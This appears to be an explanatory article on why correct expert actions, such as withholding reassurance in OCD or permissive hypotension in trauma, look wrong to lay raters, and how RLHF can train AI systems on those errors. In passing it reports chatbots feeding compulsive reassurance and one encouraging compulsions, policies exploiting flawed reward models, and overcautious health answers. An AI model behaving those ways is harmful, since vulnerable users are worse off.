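# Expert-correct actions that look wrong to non-expert human raters

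## What are these actions, and how do human ratings train AI systems?

Some correct actions by specialists look mistaken or unkind to people without the same training. Companies train and check many artificial intelligence (AI) systems with human ratings, so a rater who misjudges a correct action can teach a system to avoid it.

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have frightening, unwanted thoughts and repeat behaviours that briefly relieve the fear. Suppose someone with OCD asks a chatbot, for the fifth time that day, whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. The chatbot could give a reassuring reply, telling them that the virus does not spread that way and the handle was safe. Or it could give a supportive reply, leaving the question unanswered, acknowledging how frightening the doubt is, and offering to help them get through the next 15 minutes without checking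 or washing. Clinicians who treat OCD favour the supportive reply, because reassurance brings brief relief but helps to keep the disorder going. A non-expert may well prefer the reassuring reply, because it is true and kind and answers the question.

The door-handle question comes from Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*. They argue that a chatbot's soothing answer works like reassurance from a relative who gets drawn into the ritual, except that the relative eventually tires of it. Karr (2026), a practising psychologist, similarly complains in *Digital Reassurance Seeking in OCD* that chatbots go on reassuring at the point where a skilled therapist would stop. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tests for this by having a simulated user with OCD keep asking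 for reassurance and checking whether the chatbot supplies it every time or gently limits it.

There is little evidence on chatbots. Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether reassurance from an AI system weakens the learning on which exposure therapy (treatment by facing the feared thing) depends. They argue from its similarity to human reassurance, which clinicians have studied for much longer. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, read 100 Reddit posts about AI and OCD. One poster reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions altogether, and another that a chatbot had encouraged the compulsions. One person coded a non-random sample, so the posts show that both happen but not how often.

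A well-meaning person paid to rate chatbot replies can wrongly favor one that reassures someone with OCD, because the rater has only ordinary cases to go on, and in those reassurance is good to give. Halldorsson, Salkovskis and colleagues (2015), in *I Do Not Know What Else To Do*, interviewed ten people who cared for someone with OCD. Eight thought reassurance did harm in the long run, and three remarked that it does help people who don't have OCD. These carers had between 8 and 30 years to notice the difference.

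### What makes an action expert-correct

An **expert-correct action** is one that good outcome evidence supports in the given circumstances and that competent specialists would take.

Whether an action meets that definition depends on the circumstances. If someone without OCD asks once whether HIV spreads by door handles, the right reply is "no", and the supportive reply would be baffling. Someone who has just stepped on a discarded needle needs medical advice quickly. Zaboski and colleagues likewise say that the delay and discomfort they want to preserve in treatment are not good in themselves, and that they do not recommend an environment that never answers.

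A credential does not make an action correct either. In OCD treatment, for example, clinicians have commonly told families to withhold reassurance or ignore requests for it. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, cite studies in which this caused strong distress in patients and carers, and they compare it to turning off the water on someone who washes compulsively. They prefer to help the patient seek support. They define reassurance seeking as trying to feel more certain of being safe from harm, and support seeking as trying to get help coping with the distress. Neal and Radomsky (2019), in *What do you really need?*, described strict withholding and support to 179 people (participants, and partners or others who knew them well). Both groups rated support higher and chose it more often. This shows which approach people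 find more acceptable, but not which one makes patients better. Still, it is a reason not to quickly dismiss a lay rater who dislikes a flat refusal, since the rater may have a point even when the therapist is licensed.

The definition excludes matters of taste. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training method described below, Lambert (2026) prints two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. No later event will settle that question, but one could show, at least in principle, whether an action was expert-correct. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explicitly assumes that people could know the quality of an AI system's outputs, for instance from their consequences, even when nobody can see it at the time of rating.

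Questions on which values differ are harder to fence off. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that a rater might play:

- The rater extends the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time for.
- The rater supplies evidence, either about a fact or about what the community believes.
- The rater has some authority to decide, as a member of a representative group.

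Coyne argues that if the rating is evidence about a fact, designers should pick raters who know the subject and may leave out those who don't. Expertise doesn't matter if the rating is an exercise of authority, and the raters should then be a random, representative sample.

The door-handle case raises both kinds of question. Whether repeated reassurance makes OCD worse over the following months is a question of fact. How much distress a patient should accept this week for relief next year is partly the patient's decision, and expertise in psychology doesn't settle it. A single rating question such as "which reply is better?" combines the two. Coyne recommends that designers split ratings into separate dimensions and choose raters for each.

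### From a rater's choice to a trained system

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that get high scores from a model that predicts human ratings. It starts with a language model that developers have already taught to follow instructions, and then runs roughly as follows.

1. The system produces two outputs for the same prompt, say the reassuring and the supportive replies to the door-handle question.
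2. A rater picks the better one. A lay rater is one with no training in the subject.
3. Developers collect many such choices and fit a **reward model** to them. This is usually a second language model, altered so that it gives out a single number, a score, for any prompt and output.
4. Developers then adjust the original system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In this role the system goes by the name of **policy**: a rule that gives the probability of each output in each situation.

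Raters compare outputs because comparing is easier than writing. Few people could write a good reply to a frightened patient, but nearly anyone can read two replies and pick one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of the method, adds that properties such as tone and politeness are hard to capture in a single "correct" answer.

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the **Bradley–Terry formula**, which dates from 1952:

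P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here A and B are two outputs for the same prompt, and P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A. The reward model gives A and B the scores r_A and r_B. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The formula turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores one point higher than B, raters should pick A about 73% of the time, and if A scores three points higher, they should pick it about 95% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would leave these probabilities the same.

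The training procedure fits the reward model to the raters' choices. For each comparison, it takes the probability that the reward model gave to the reply the rater chose, and imposes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and about 2.3 if it was 10%. The procedure adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty. If 70 raters in 100 pick the reassuring reply, the best-fitting scores put it about 0.85 above the supportive one.

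The score estimates what raters will choose. The formula has no term for the patient, so the score reflects what is good for the person with OCD only to the extent that the raters' choices do.

In the last step, developers reward the policy for high scores and subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward model instead of getting better. The penalty limits how far training can push the policy, but it does not correct errors in the scores.

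Ratings also depend on the instructions developers give raters. Coyne quotes OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, an early RLHF system, which asked raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could take that as a question about company policy, community standards, or their own opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that one rater may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. A rater who reads it as informative will easily prefer the reassuring reply in the door-handle comparison, because the supportive reply withholds the information the person asked for.

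Lambert describes RLHF as now one of several stages in how companies refine a language model. For tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, developers now train on the result of that check instead of a rater's opinion. Many projects also replace human raters with AI ones, partly because human data is expensive. But no program can check a reply to a frightened patient in this way, so a person or an AI still has to judge it. Using an AI rater moves the problem to whatever taught that rater what a good reply looks like.

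### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Some rater mistakes, such as misreading a reply or clicking the wrong button, are **random errors**. They have no consistent direction, so they cancel out with enough ratings. A **systematic error** is one that many raters make in the same direction, so more ratings do not remove it.

Suppose the supportive reply is the better of the two, and raters vote independently, with the majority deciding. In one group, each rater has a 70% chance of picking the supportive reply, because the raters broadly understand the case but sometimes make mistakes. In another group, each rater has only a 30% chance, because most of them believe that a kind person answers the question.

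| Number of raters | Chance of a wrong verdict if each is right 70% of the time | Chance of a wrong verdict if each is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 11 | 8% | 92% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

With 101 raters, the group that understands the case is almost never wrong, but the group with the shared mistake almost always is. Hiring more raters from the second group increases confidence in the wrong answer. Agreement between raters is a common check on the quality of ratings, but it doesn't help much here because people who share a mistake agree with one another.

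Ghafouri and colleagues examined two sets of human ratings and found that raters' inconsistencies tended in particular directions rather than varying randomly. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Most of this inconsistency concerns unsteady opinions on contested questions, which is a different problem from not knowing medicine, but it weakens the assumption that errors in rating data cancel out.

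*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) says that raters often judge short-sightedly and may neglect longer-term consequences, which is closer to the door-handle case. The supportive reply's drawback appears in the first minute and its benefit weeks later, so a short-sighted rater is especially likely to misjudge it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a bias in ratings could affect the policy. The reward model can absorb the bias, and training the policy against that reward model can then amplify it. The paper is about the conditions in which raters work, and it presents the effect as plausible and testable, but a bias caused by missing knowledge would spread the same way.

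A judge who marks a correct action as wrong makes a **false rejection**, and a judge who marks a wrong action as correct makes a **false approval**. A rater comparing two replies can make both errors at once. For example, a rater who chooses the reassuring reply to the fifth door-handle question rejects the correct reply and approves the wrong one. When judges assess one action at a time, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. In the extreme case, a judge who approved everything would make no false rejections but would catch no wrong actions. Similarly, a rater who has just learned that reassurance feeds OCD may stop marking down good supportive replies, but may also start approving curt refusals, or a reply that offers breathing exercises to the person who trod on the needle.

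Researchers study the general problem as **scalable oversight**, which covers methods that help people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge well unaided. UK AISI describes the idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable. For example, a second AI system might assist the rater, or two AI systems might argue opposite sides in front of the rater. Much of this work looks ahead to systems that outperform every human at the task. The door-handle case is milder because specialists can already judge it, but they are not the ones rating. Researchers can therefore use such cases to test the methods, comparing an assisted lay rater's verdict with the specialists' and with what happened to patients. So far the methods have made progress in limited settings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026,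 reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

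## Why does exposure therapy look harmful when it helps?

Exposure therapy treats a fear by having the patient deliberately face what they fear, in safe conditions, and stay with it. An observer would see a therapist ask a frightened person to do something frightening and then decline to promise that it will be fine. The supportive reply to the fifth door-handle question is partly based on this treatment.

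### How avoidance and reassurance keep a fear going

Suppose a man walks to work because he believes that if he panics on a crowded bus, he will have a heart attack and die. Walking brings immediate relief, which makes him more likely to walk tomorrow, and he never finds out what would have happened on the bus. Or suppose he takes the bus but stares at his phone the whole way. Psychologists call this a **safety behaviour**, something a person does to prevent the feared outcome or make it less severe. He arrives unharmed, but he can attribute that to the phone, so he keeps the belief.

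Reassurance is a safety behaviour that needs a second party. Wang's (2026) bachelor's thesis on chatbots, *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, gives the usual clinical account. Someone who gets reassurance doesn't learn that things would have turned out fine without it, or that they already knew enough to cope. Over time, they also need more reassurance to get the same brief relief. Zaboski and colleagues add that when relatives answer repeated questions or help the person avoid things, symptoms often worsen and treatment tends to work less well.

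### A course of treatment

*Exposure Therapy Challenges Patient Expectations*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a 2023 study by Andre Pittig and colleagues of 605 German patients with severe anxiety disorders, who had been ill for an average of 13 to 14 years. Treatment took 14 sessions: four for planning, eight that included exposure exercises with the therapist, and two follow-ups over the next four months. Patients were also given exercises to do alone between the exposure sessions.

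During planning, the therapist and patient typically draw up a graded list of feared situations. *Treatment hurts* (Furnham, Wilson and colleagues, 2013) describes a list that starts with something mildly difficult and ends with something most people would find challenging. The man who fears buses might start by standing at a bus stop, then ride one stop on an empty bus, and finish with a crowded bus at rush hour.

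Each exercise in Pittig's study tested one specific prediction. For a patient about to take a bus, "I will get a heart attack and die" is a good prediction because the ride can prove it wrong. "I will be very anxious" would be less useful because it will probably come true, and "something bad will happen" is too vague to test. The patient then takes the bus without looking at his phone.

For OCD, the exercise has a second half. After touching the door handle, the patient does not wash, check or ask anyone whether it was safe. This is called response prevention, and the full treatment is **exposure and response prevention** (ERP). Washing would end the uncertainty before the patient had learned anything from it.

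Afterwards, patient and therapist review what happened. In Pittig's study, patients rated the threat they expected from 0 to 100% before each exercise, then rated the threat they had actually met and the threat they would expect next time. Suppose the man on the bus gives 90% before, 20% after, and 45% for the next ride. His expectation was 70 points too high and has dropped by 45, so his learning rate is 45/70, or about 64%. Across the study, expectations were on average 71 points too high and dropped by 48, and the average learning rate was 65%. A quarter of patients had learning rates below 50%, and another quarter above 83%.

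The size of the gap did not predict who got better. Patients improved most if their expectations changed, so a frightening exercise seems to do little good unless the patient learns from it. Exercises done with a therapist produced larger changes than those done alone.

### Two accounts of why it works

The older explanation for why exposure works is **habituation**, in which the fear response fades with long or repeated contact and the memory that drives it changes. The newer one is **inhibitory learning**. On this account, the old link between buses and heart attacks stays in memory, but the patient builds a competing link between buses and safety through the surprise of the predicted heart attack not happening.

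The two accounts differ on what a good session looks like. If habituation is right, fear should fall during the session, and a calm patient at the end is a sign of success. If inhibitory learning is right, a session can be excellent even if the patient leaves shaking, provided they stayed long enough to see that what they predicted didn't happen. A rater who judges by the patient's distress would be misled early in the session on either account, and might be misled until the end if inhibitory learning is right.

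Pittig's results fit inhibitory learning fairly well, but virtual reality is harder to explain this way. A patient on a simulated flight knows it cannot crash, so it is hard to see which prediction fails. Yet the same article reports that virtual exposure often works as well as real-life exposure. Habituation might explain that better, but how much fear patients feel in the simulation has not tracked how much they improve. A third possible explanation is that patients learn they can handle being afraid. Kristen Benito and colleagues, whose 2024 research agenda the article also covers, think researchers have been too quick to treat these explanations as rivals.

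### How well it works

The evidence that exposure works is much stronger than the evidence on why it works. Researchers usually report the effect as g or d, the difference between two groups' average outcomes in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. *Effectiveness of Video Teletherapy in Treating Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder in Children and Adolescents* cites a meta-analysis of 1,796 people that compared remote cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) that included ERP with control conditions. It found g = 0.936 for OCD symptoms, and no significant difference from face-to-face treatment. If symptoms are normally distributed, an effect of that size would leave the average treated patient better off than about 82% of the control group.

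That still leaves many patients with symptoms. In *Randomized trial of the efficacy of trial-based cognitive therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a small study, the ERP group's average score fell from 26.8 to 15.2 on the standard 40-point severity scale, or from severe OCD to roughly the border between mild and moderate. The comparison group received a form of cognitive therapy and went from 24.9 to 13.2, so exposure isn't the only treatment that works.

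The trial protocol *Support on four paws* cites repeated findings that exposure-based treatments beat placebo and other active controls for anxiety and trauma-related disorders, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). A single session can sometimes successfully treat a specific phobia. But Benito and colleagues report that just under 50% of patients have a clinically significant reduction in anxiety. They also report that 61% of children treated for OCD were still in remission seven to nine years later, while only 20% to 50% of adolescents treated for anxiety, OCD or PTSD were in remission after six years. An expert can therefore be right to offer exposure to a patient who doesn't improve, and a rater who sees that outcome hasn't necessarily seen a mistake.

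Exposure therapy's success with anxiety does not carry over to every condition. *Effect of internet-delivered exposure therapy versus healthy lifestyle promotion*, a trial with 161 patients who had persistent physical symptoms, found no advantage for exposure on its main measure (d = 0.14).

Exposure therapy doesn't seem to drive patients away in large numbers, as we would expect if it were as cruel as it looks. *Dropout rates in exposure with response prevention for obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2016) pooled 21 trials with 1,400 participants and found that 14.7% dropped out. The review *When Attempts to Help Backfire* found two trials in young people that compared exposure-based CBT with another treatment, and dropout did not differ in either. In childhood OCD, exposure-based treatment had lower dropout than the alternatives. Another study in the review found that introducing exposure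 did not damage the relationship between therapist and child.

Some patients do get worse. *In the Absence of Effects* puts the figure at about 5% to 10% for psychological treatment of depression and anxiety in general, and the odds of getting worse are lower than for people left on a waiting list. In the trial on physical symptoms, 22% of the exposure group reported an adverse event, typically a short-term rise in symptoms, compared with 19% of the group that got lifestyle advice.

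A temporary rise in anxiety is common during exposure therapy, and it is what an outsider sees. *Efficacy of internet-delivered acceptance and commitment therapy for severe health anxiety* tested a related treatment, and 36% of patients reported increased anxiety during it. None of them had deteriorated at the six-month follow-up, compared with 11.6% of the group given a discussion forum instead.

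### When exposure is the wrong treatment

Exposure is for fears that are out of proportion to the danger. Someone who is afraid of a violent partner needs protection and should not practice being in the same room as them. The treatment also requires the patient's agreement. In Pittig's study, the patient and therapist designed each exercise together. A chatbot therefore should not impose an exercise on a stranger who has asked about germs.

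Some patients need closer watching during exposure therapy. *The effectiveness and tolerability of trauma‐focused psychotherapies for psychotic symptoms* reviewed 14 studies of exposure-based trauma therapy in people with psychotic symptoms. Five studies reported that no harm occurred, and four reported a brief early worsening that later resolved, sometimes with one extra session or conversation. Another four didn't report on harm. In the remaining study, 4 of 47 participants dropped out because of stress and growing instability, and they may not have recovered.

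Children may need their parents involved, though not always in the same way. In a trial with 254 young people, described by the Association for Psychological Science, training parents to stop rewarding avoidance helped most in families where parents had often rewarded it.

### What the public makes of it

Most of the 964 US adults surveyed by Arch and colleagues (2015), in *The credibility of exposure therapy*, had no view of the treatment because they hadn't heard of it. Participants rated its credibility after reading only a definition, and again after reading a rationale randomly chosen from several theoretical approaches. Their ratings rose after the rationale, with little difference between theories. They rose more among people who had started with a negative view and among people with less education.

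This suggests that briefing raters could help, but the evidence is limited. Everyone read some rationale, so part of the rise could come from being asked twice. People who accept that a treatment sounds sensible may also still recoil from a specific reply that leaves someone frightened.

Furnham and colleagues found something like that split, although they were asking a different question. They had 106 people in libraries, coffee bars and railway stations around London rate 30 treatments for four disorders, from 1 (works very well) to 7 (not at all). For OCD, "seeing a therapist who requires you to face your fears" had the best average rating of any treatment, 2.8, while avoiding anxiety-provoking situations averaged 5.4. These people understood the principle, and they also expected facing fears to hurt.

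But the ratings were much worse when the questionnaire described the activity without a therapist. For OCD, "practicing the fear-evoking activity" got 4.4, and continuing with daily tasks regardless of anxiety got 5.2, hardly better than avoidance. Perhaps people trust the therapist more than the method. If so, they may trust a chatbot less than a clinician who says the same thing. The sample was young, and about 40% had formally studied psychology, medicine or a related subject, so the general public may be less well informed.

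Exposure therapy's reputation is therefore worse than the survey evidence suggests. Richard and Gloster wrote in 2007 that exposure has a "public relations problem", and *Exposure to exposure*, a protocol for training therapists, repeats the phrase. It explains that many people picture "flooding", which means pushing someone into a situation so hard that it overwhelms them. Therapists use a graded list to avoid this, but someone who sees a single exercise from near the top of the list, without the weeks that led up to it, could easily mistake it for flooding.

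### Therapists' own reservations

*Exposure to exposure* says that therapists tend to picture flooding too. Deacon and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure such beliefs and tested it on 637 practitioners. The practitioners also read case descriptions of exposure with four anxious patients and rated how worried they were about the patient's ability to cope, the ethics of the exercise, the risk of harm, and their own discomfort.

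These worries affect the treatment patients receive. *Clinician Maladaptive Anxious Avoidance in the Context of Implementation of Evidence-Based Interventions* reports that fewer than a third of clinicians routinely use exposure with patients who are likely to benefit. Clinicians who feel more anxious during an exercise are more likely to stop it early, or to coach the patient in deep breathing or muscle relaxation, which undermines its purpose because the calming advice becomes another safety behaviour. *Examining Community Clinicians Use of Imaginal Exposure with Childhood Anxiety Disorders* found that therapists with more negative beliefs used distraction and thought stopping (telling the child to cut off the upsetting thought) more. More than half of the therapists often or always had children imagine the feared situation instead of facing it, while 15.1% often or always left the office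 to do an exposure.

Other therapists like the treatment. In *On the use of exposure therapy in the treatment of anxiety disorders*, 490 Dutch cognitive behavioural therapists rated its credibility 7.16 out of 8 on average, and few said they avoided it. Specific training probably matters more than job title, and two studies found that clinicians delivered exposure better when their training dealt directly with their own anxiety about it. So a company that hired clinicians to rate replies to anxious users could still get some who mark down the reply that supports exposure, for much the same reason a lay rater would. Even clinicians who know the treatment may disagree about a particular reply, as psychiatrists often do.

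### What chatbots do

Chatbots can name the right treatments. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, gave 41 language models short case descriptions and asked for recommendations. CBT appeared in 92.5% of responses on generalised anxiety and 92.1% on social anxiety. But recommending CBT to someone is easier than withholding an answer when that person comes back frightened and wants one.

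In a thesis, Wang tested something closer to that. Wang gave four models the same 360 Reddit posts, in which people sought reassurance about their health, relationships, decisions or morals, and had GPT-5.4 score the replies. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour.

| Model | Gave excessive certainty | Told the user what to conclude or do | Prolonged the discussion | Pointed out the reassurance-seeking |
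|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 78% | 91% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 61% | 69% | 38% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 98% | 99% | 3% | 19% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 96% | 93% | 1% | 23% |

These numbers look bad partly because the scoring is strict. One 21-year-old was terrified of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and wanted to hear that thinking about it couldn't cause it. GPT-5.4 correctly said that it couldn't, and the reply counted as excessive certainty. That is a good answer for someone asking for the first time. GPT-5.4 also scored its own replies and those of competing models.

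By contrast, Claude refused to reassure a user who was leaving a ten-year relationship and begged to hear that it wasn't a mistake. It added that "no answer I give will truly settle this for you". The thesis counts this reply as good practice, but a rater could easily find it cold.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, got a more favourable result. They ran 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots, and an AI judge scored how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was. Of the five vulnerabilities tested, the chatbots' behaviour was least concerning with simulated users who had OCD. Of the six kinds of request, it was least concerning when users wanted reassurance. Newer models mostly did better than older ones, with the exception of xAI's Grok. All nine chatbots have since been superseded.

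Chatbots may handle OCD fairly well, or the overall score, which runs from no concern to clearly harmful, may be poor at detecting harm this subtle. When conversations with OCD users did go wrong, the problems were dependence, avoidance and reassurance, which built up over several turns. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that one reason is that training reinforces behaviour that supports most people but worsens the illness in some users. Their audit did not test that explanation.

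Reports from users and clinicians are consistent with this worry but don't show how common the problem is. In Barkhuff's sample of 100 Reddit posts, 31 described compulsions that involved AI. One poster's friends seemed to think the poster had improved because the questions had stopped, but the poster was taking them all to ChatGPT. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a woman in her mid-20s who came to depend on ChatGPT to write emails, interpret social situations and make decisions, and grew uncomfortable doing these things herself. Elias Aboujaoude, a psychiatrist who works with OCD and anxiety patients at Stanford, told Crisis Now that such patterns had become more evident over the previous six to ten months.

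Making chatbots more cautious would not necessarily help. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that overly cautious health answers are dangerous for people with OCD and anxiety. A reply to the door-handle question that lists every remote possibility and recommends a test gives the person new things to fear. According to the paper, such people shouldn't use chatbots for reassurance, but many don't know they have a disorder. It cites earlier research on online health searches, in which fewer than 4% of users knew that searching could be counterproductive.

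Developers can also build chatbots to deliver exposure. *VChatter* (Zhang, Tsang and Peng, 2025) describes a system in which one AI agent plans the exercises and two others play people for a socially anxious user to talk to, in situations of low, medium and high difficulty. *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (2026) describes a tool that writes realistic scenes for users to imagine. Users and mental health professionals praised it for keeping anxiety high enough to be useful without overwhelming the user. In both projects, users know that the discomfort is intended, but someone rating an ordinary chatbot's reply may not know this.

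## Why do emergency doctors keep blood pressure low or pass over the sickest?

In emergency medicine, a number on a monitor can be a poor guide to whether treatment is working, just as a patient's fear is during exposure therapy. Suppose paramedics bring in a 25-year-old man with a stab wound to the abdomen. He is pale but talking, and his systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure with each heartbeat) is 85 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), when about 120 would be normal. The team puts a drip in his arm, gives him almost no fluid through it, and hurries him to the operating theatre. His brother, watching, might think they had forgotten to treat him.

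In **permissive hypotension**, doctors deliberately leave a bleeding patient's blood pressure below normal until someone has stopped the bleeding. Kenyon and Leighton (2024), in *Control of Haemorrhage in Orthopaedic Trauma*, explain that "permissive" refers to a calculated risk. Doctors accept less blood flow to the organs for a while in the hope that a firmer clot forms and the patient loses less blood overall.

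### Why raising the pressure can make bleeding worse

A paramedic can press on a bleeding arm or tie a tourniquet around it, but can't do either to an artery deep in the abdomen. Until surgery, the patient depends largely on their own clots.

Giving fluid through a drip raises blood pressure, which can push a fresh clot out of the hole it was plugging. *Hypotensive Resuscitation among Trauma Patients*, a review of the practice, uses the trauma doctors' phrase for this, "popping the clot". The patient then bleeds faster, the pressure falls again, and the team may respond with more fluid.

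Fluid also dilutes the blood. The standard drip fluids are crystalloids, which are essentially salt water and contain no red cells or clotting factors. Suppose the man had 5 litres of blood and has lost 1.5. If the team replaces the 1.5 litres with salt water, and all of it stays in his vessels, he is back to 5 litres, but each litre has only 70% of its normal red cells and clotting factors. His blood pressure may improve even though his blood now clots less well and carries less oxygen.

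The fluid is also often cold. Two litres at room temperature (20°C) would cool a 70 kg adult by just over half a degree, and cold blood clots less well. Schreiber, Meier and colleagues (2015), in *A controlled resuscitation strategy is feasible and safe in hypotensive trauma patients*, add that the high chloride content of some of these fluids may make the blood more acidic. Trauma doctors call cold, acidic blood and failed clotting the "lethal triad", because each makes the others worse. Ritiu, Popovici and colleagues (2026), in *Cellular and Molecular Mechanisms of Hemorrhagic Shock*, write that large amounts of crystalloid may also strip the protective lining from blood vessels, so that more fluid leaks into the tissues.

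Low blood pressure is dangerous too. Ritiu and colleagues explain that as blood flow drops, tissues at first compensate by taking a larger share of the oxygen from the blood that reaches them. Once the patient has lost about 30% of their blood, the tissues can't extract much more, and cells start to die. Permissive hypotension is therefore only a temporary measure until surgery. Kenyon and Leighton also warn that much of the early support for it came from animal experiments, in which the benefit could shrink or reverse depending on where the animal was bleeding.

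### Experts used to do the opposite

For most of the twentieth century, a trauma specialist would probably have been as alarmed as the brother. Schreiber and colleagues describe the traditional treatment as giving fluid aggressively to restore normal blood pressure, and the American College of Surgeons taught doctors to start with one to two litres of crystalloid.

Correcting low blood pressure made sense because patients in shock who have it die more often. Animal studies also supported the approach, finding that it took large volumes of fluid and blood to make up for a haemorrhage. But those studies used *controlled* haemorrhage, in which the experimenter decides how much blood the animal loses. Raising the pressure is much safer in those animals than in the man with the stab wound, because they have no open wound that it could reopen.

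In 1918, the physiologist Walter Cannon and colleagues recognised that giving fluid before bleeding was under control could make the bleeding worse. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *Evidence Based EMS Permissive Hypotension in Trauma*, most doctors then forgot the advice for decades, despite several animal studies in the 1950s and 1960s. An AI system trained on the ratings of trauma specialists in 1985 would probably have learned to give too much fluid.

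### The trials

The modern debate started with a trial by Bickell, Wall and colleagues (1994), *Immediate versus delayed fluid resuscitation for hypotensive patients with penetrating torso injuries*. They studied 598 adults with gunshot or stab wounds to the torso and a systolic pressure of 90 or lower. One group got fluid straight away, in the ambulance and the trauma centre, while the other got a drip line but no fluid until they reached the operating theatre.

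In the delayed group, 203 of 289 patients (70%) survived to leave hospital, compared with 193 of 309 (62%) in the immediate group (P = 0.04). At face value, that is one extra survivor for every 13 patients whose fluid was delayed. Among patients who survived surgery, 23% of the delayed group and 30% of the immediate group had complications such as infection and kidney failure, though that difference could be due to chance.

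The trial had weaknesses. The Bottom Line's *Bickell*, a critical appraisal of the trial, notes that the day of the week determined each patient's treatment, so staff knew the assignment in advance. The trial also ran at a single centre that got patients into surgery quickly, and the result may not hold where patients take longer to reach surgery.

According to the same appraisal, patients in the delayed group received an average of 386 ml of fluid before surgery, and those in the immediate group received 2,611 ml. But by the time surgery began, average blood pressure was nearly the same, at 113 in one group and 112 in the other. The trial is therefore decent evidence for giving less fluid before surgery, but much weaker evidence for the usual reading, that lower pressure is good in itself.

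A 2002 trial tested pressure more directly by assigning 110 patients in shock from bleeding to a target systolic pressure of either 70 or above 100. Four patients died in each group. With so few deaths, the trial could have detected only a very large difference. The doctors also didn't achieve the pressures they were aiming for. The average was 100 in the low group and 114 in the other.

Schreiber and colleagues ran the comparison in ambulances, with 192 patients and 19 emergency services in the US and Canada. The standard group was meant to get two litres of fluid immediately, then more to keep systolic pressure at 110. The restricted group got 250 ml at a time, and only if their systolic pressure was below 70 or they had no pulse at the wrist. Crews opened a sealed container to find out which treatment to give, and the researchers put a bottle of water in the restricted kits so that nobody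 could guess from the weight.

Within 24 hours, 5% of the restricted group and 15% of the standard group had died. The numbers were small, 5 deaths against 14, and after adjustment for age and injuries the difference was compatible with chance. The trial was a pilot, designed to check that crews could follow the protocol. Its result also doesn't quite match the 1994 one, because the apparent benefit was all in patients with blunt injuries, such as those from car crashes. Among patients with stab and gunshot wounds, 9% died in each group.

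A later trial in Houston compared two minimum targets, 50 and 65, for **mean arterial pressure** during surgery. This measure averages the pressure over the whole heartbeat, so it is lower than the systolic figure (a healthy reading of 120 over 80 has a mean of about 93). According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the 2011 interim report on the first 90 patients, 2.3% of the low-target group died in the 24 hours after reaching intensive care, compared with 17.4% of the high-target group. Early results like these need careful reading.

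Carrick, Morrison and colleagues reported the final result in 2016, in *Intraoperative hypotensive resuscitation for patients undergoing laparotomy or thoracotomy for trauma*. They had planned for 271 patients but stopped at 168, partly because they no longer expected to find a clear difference. At 30 days, 21.4% of the low-target group and 26.3% of the other group had died (P = 0.47). Once again the pressures had barely differed, with averages of 65.5 and 69.1. The targets were minimums, and anaesthetists weren't allowed to lower the pressure of patients who kept it above the target unaided, as many did.

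Dutton's editorial on the trial, *Hypotensive Resuscitation*, objected that the trial ignored the anaesthetic, which itself affects blood pressure. A patient with a low reading might be short of blood or might just be well anaesthetised. Acute kidney injury occurred in 13% of the low-target group and 30% of the other group, which counts against the worry that low pressure deprives the kidneys of blood. *Bimodal distribution of trauma-related acute kidney injury (TrAKI)* (Sertaridou, Alexopoulou and Papaioannou, 2026) explains how kidney injury could occur in either group, since poor blood flow harms the kidneys and aggressive fluid can too.

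### Adding the trials together

Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Permissive hypotension versus conventional resuscitation strategies in adult trauma patients*, pooled five randomised trials with 1,158 patients. The odds of dying were 30% lower with permissive hypotension (odds ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.92). If 30 in 100 patients would die with conventional treatment, about 23 would die with permissive hypotension. Patients treated this way also lost less blood and needed fewer transfusions. Tran and colleagues rated the trials as poor to moderate in quality, and most were too small to show a difference on their own.

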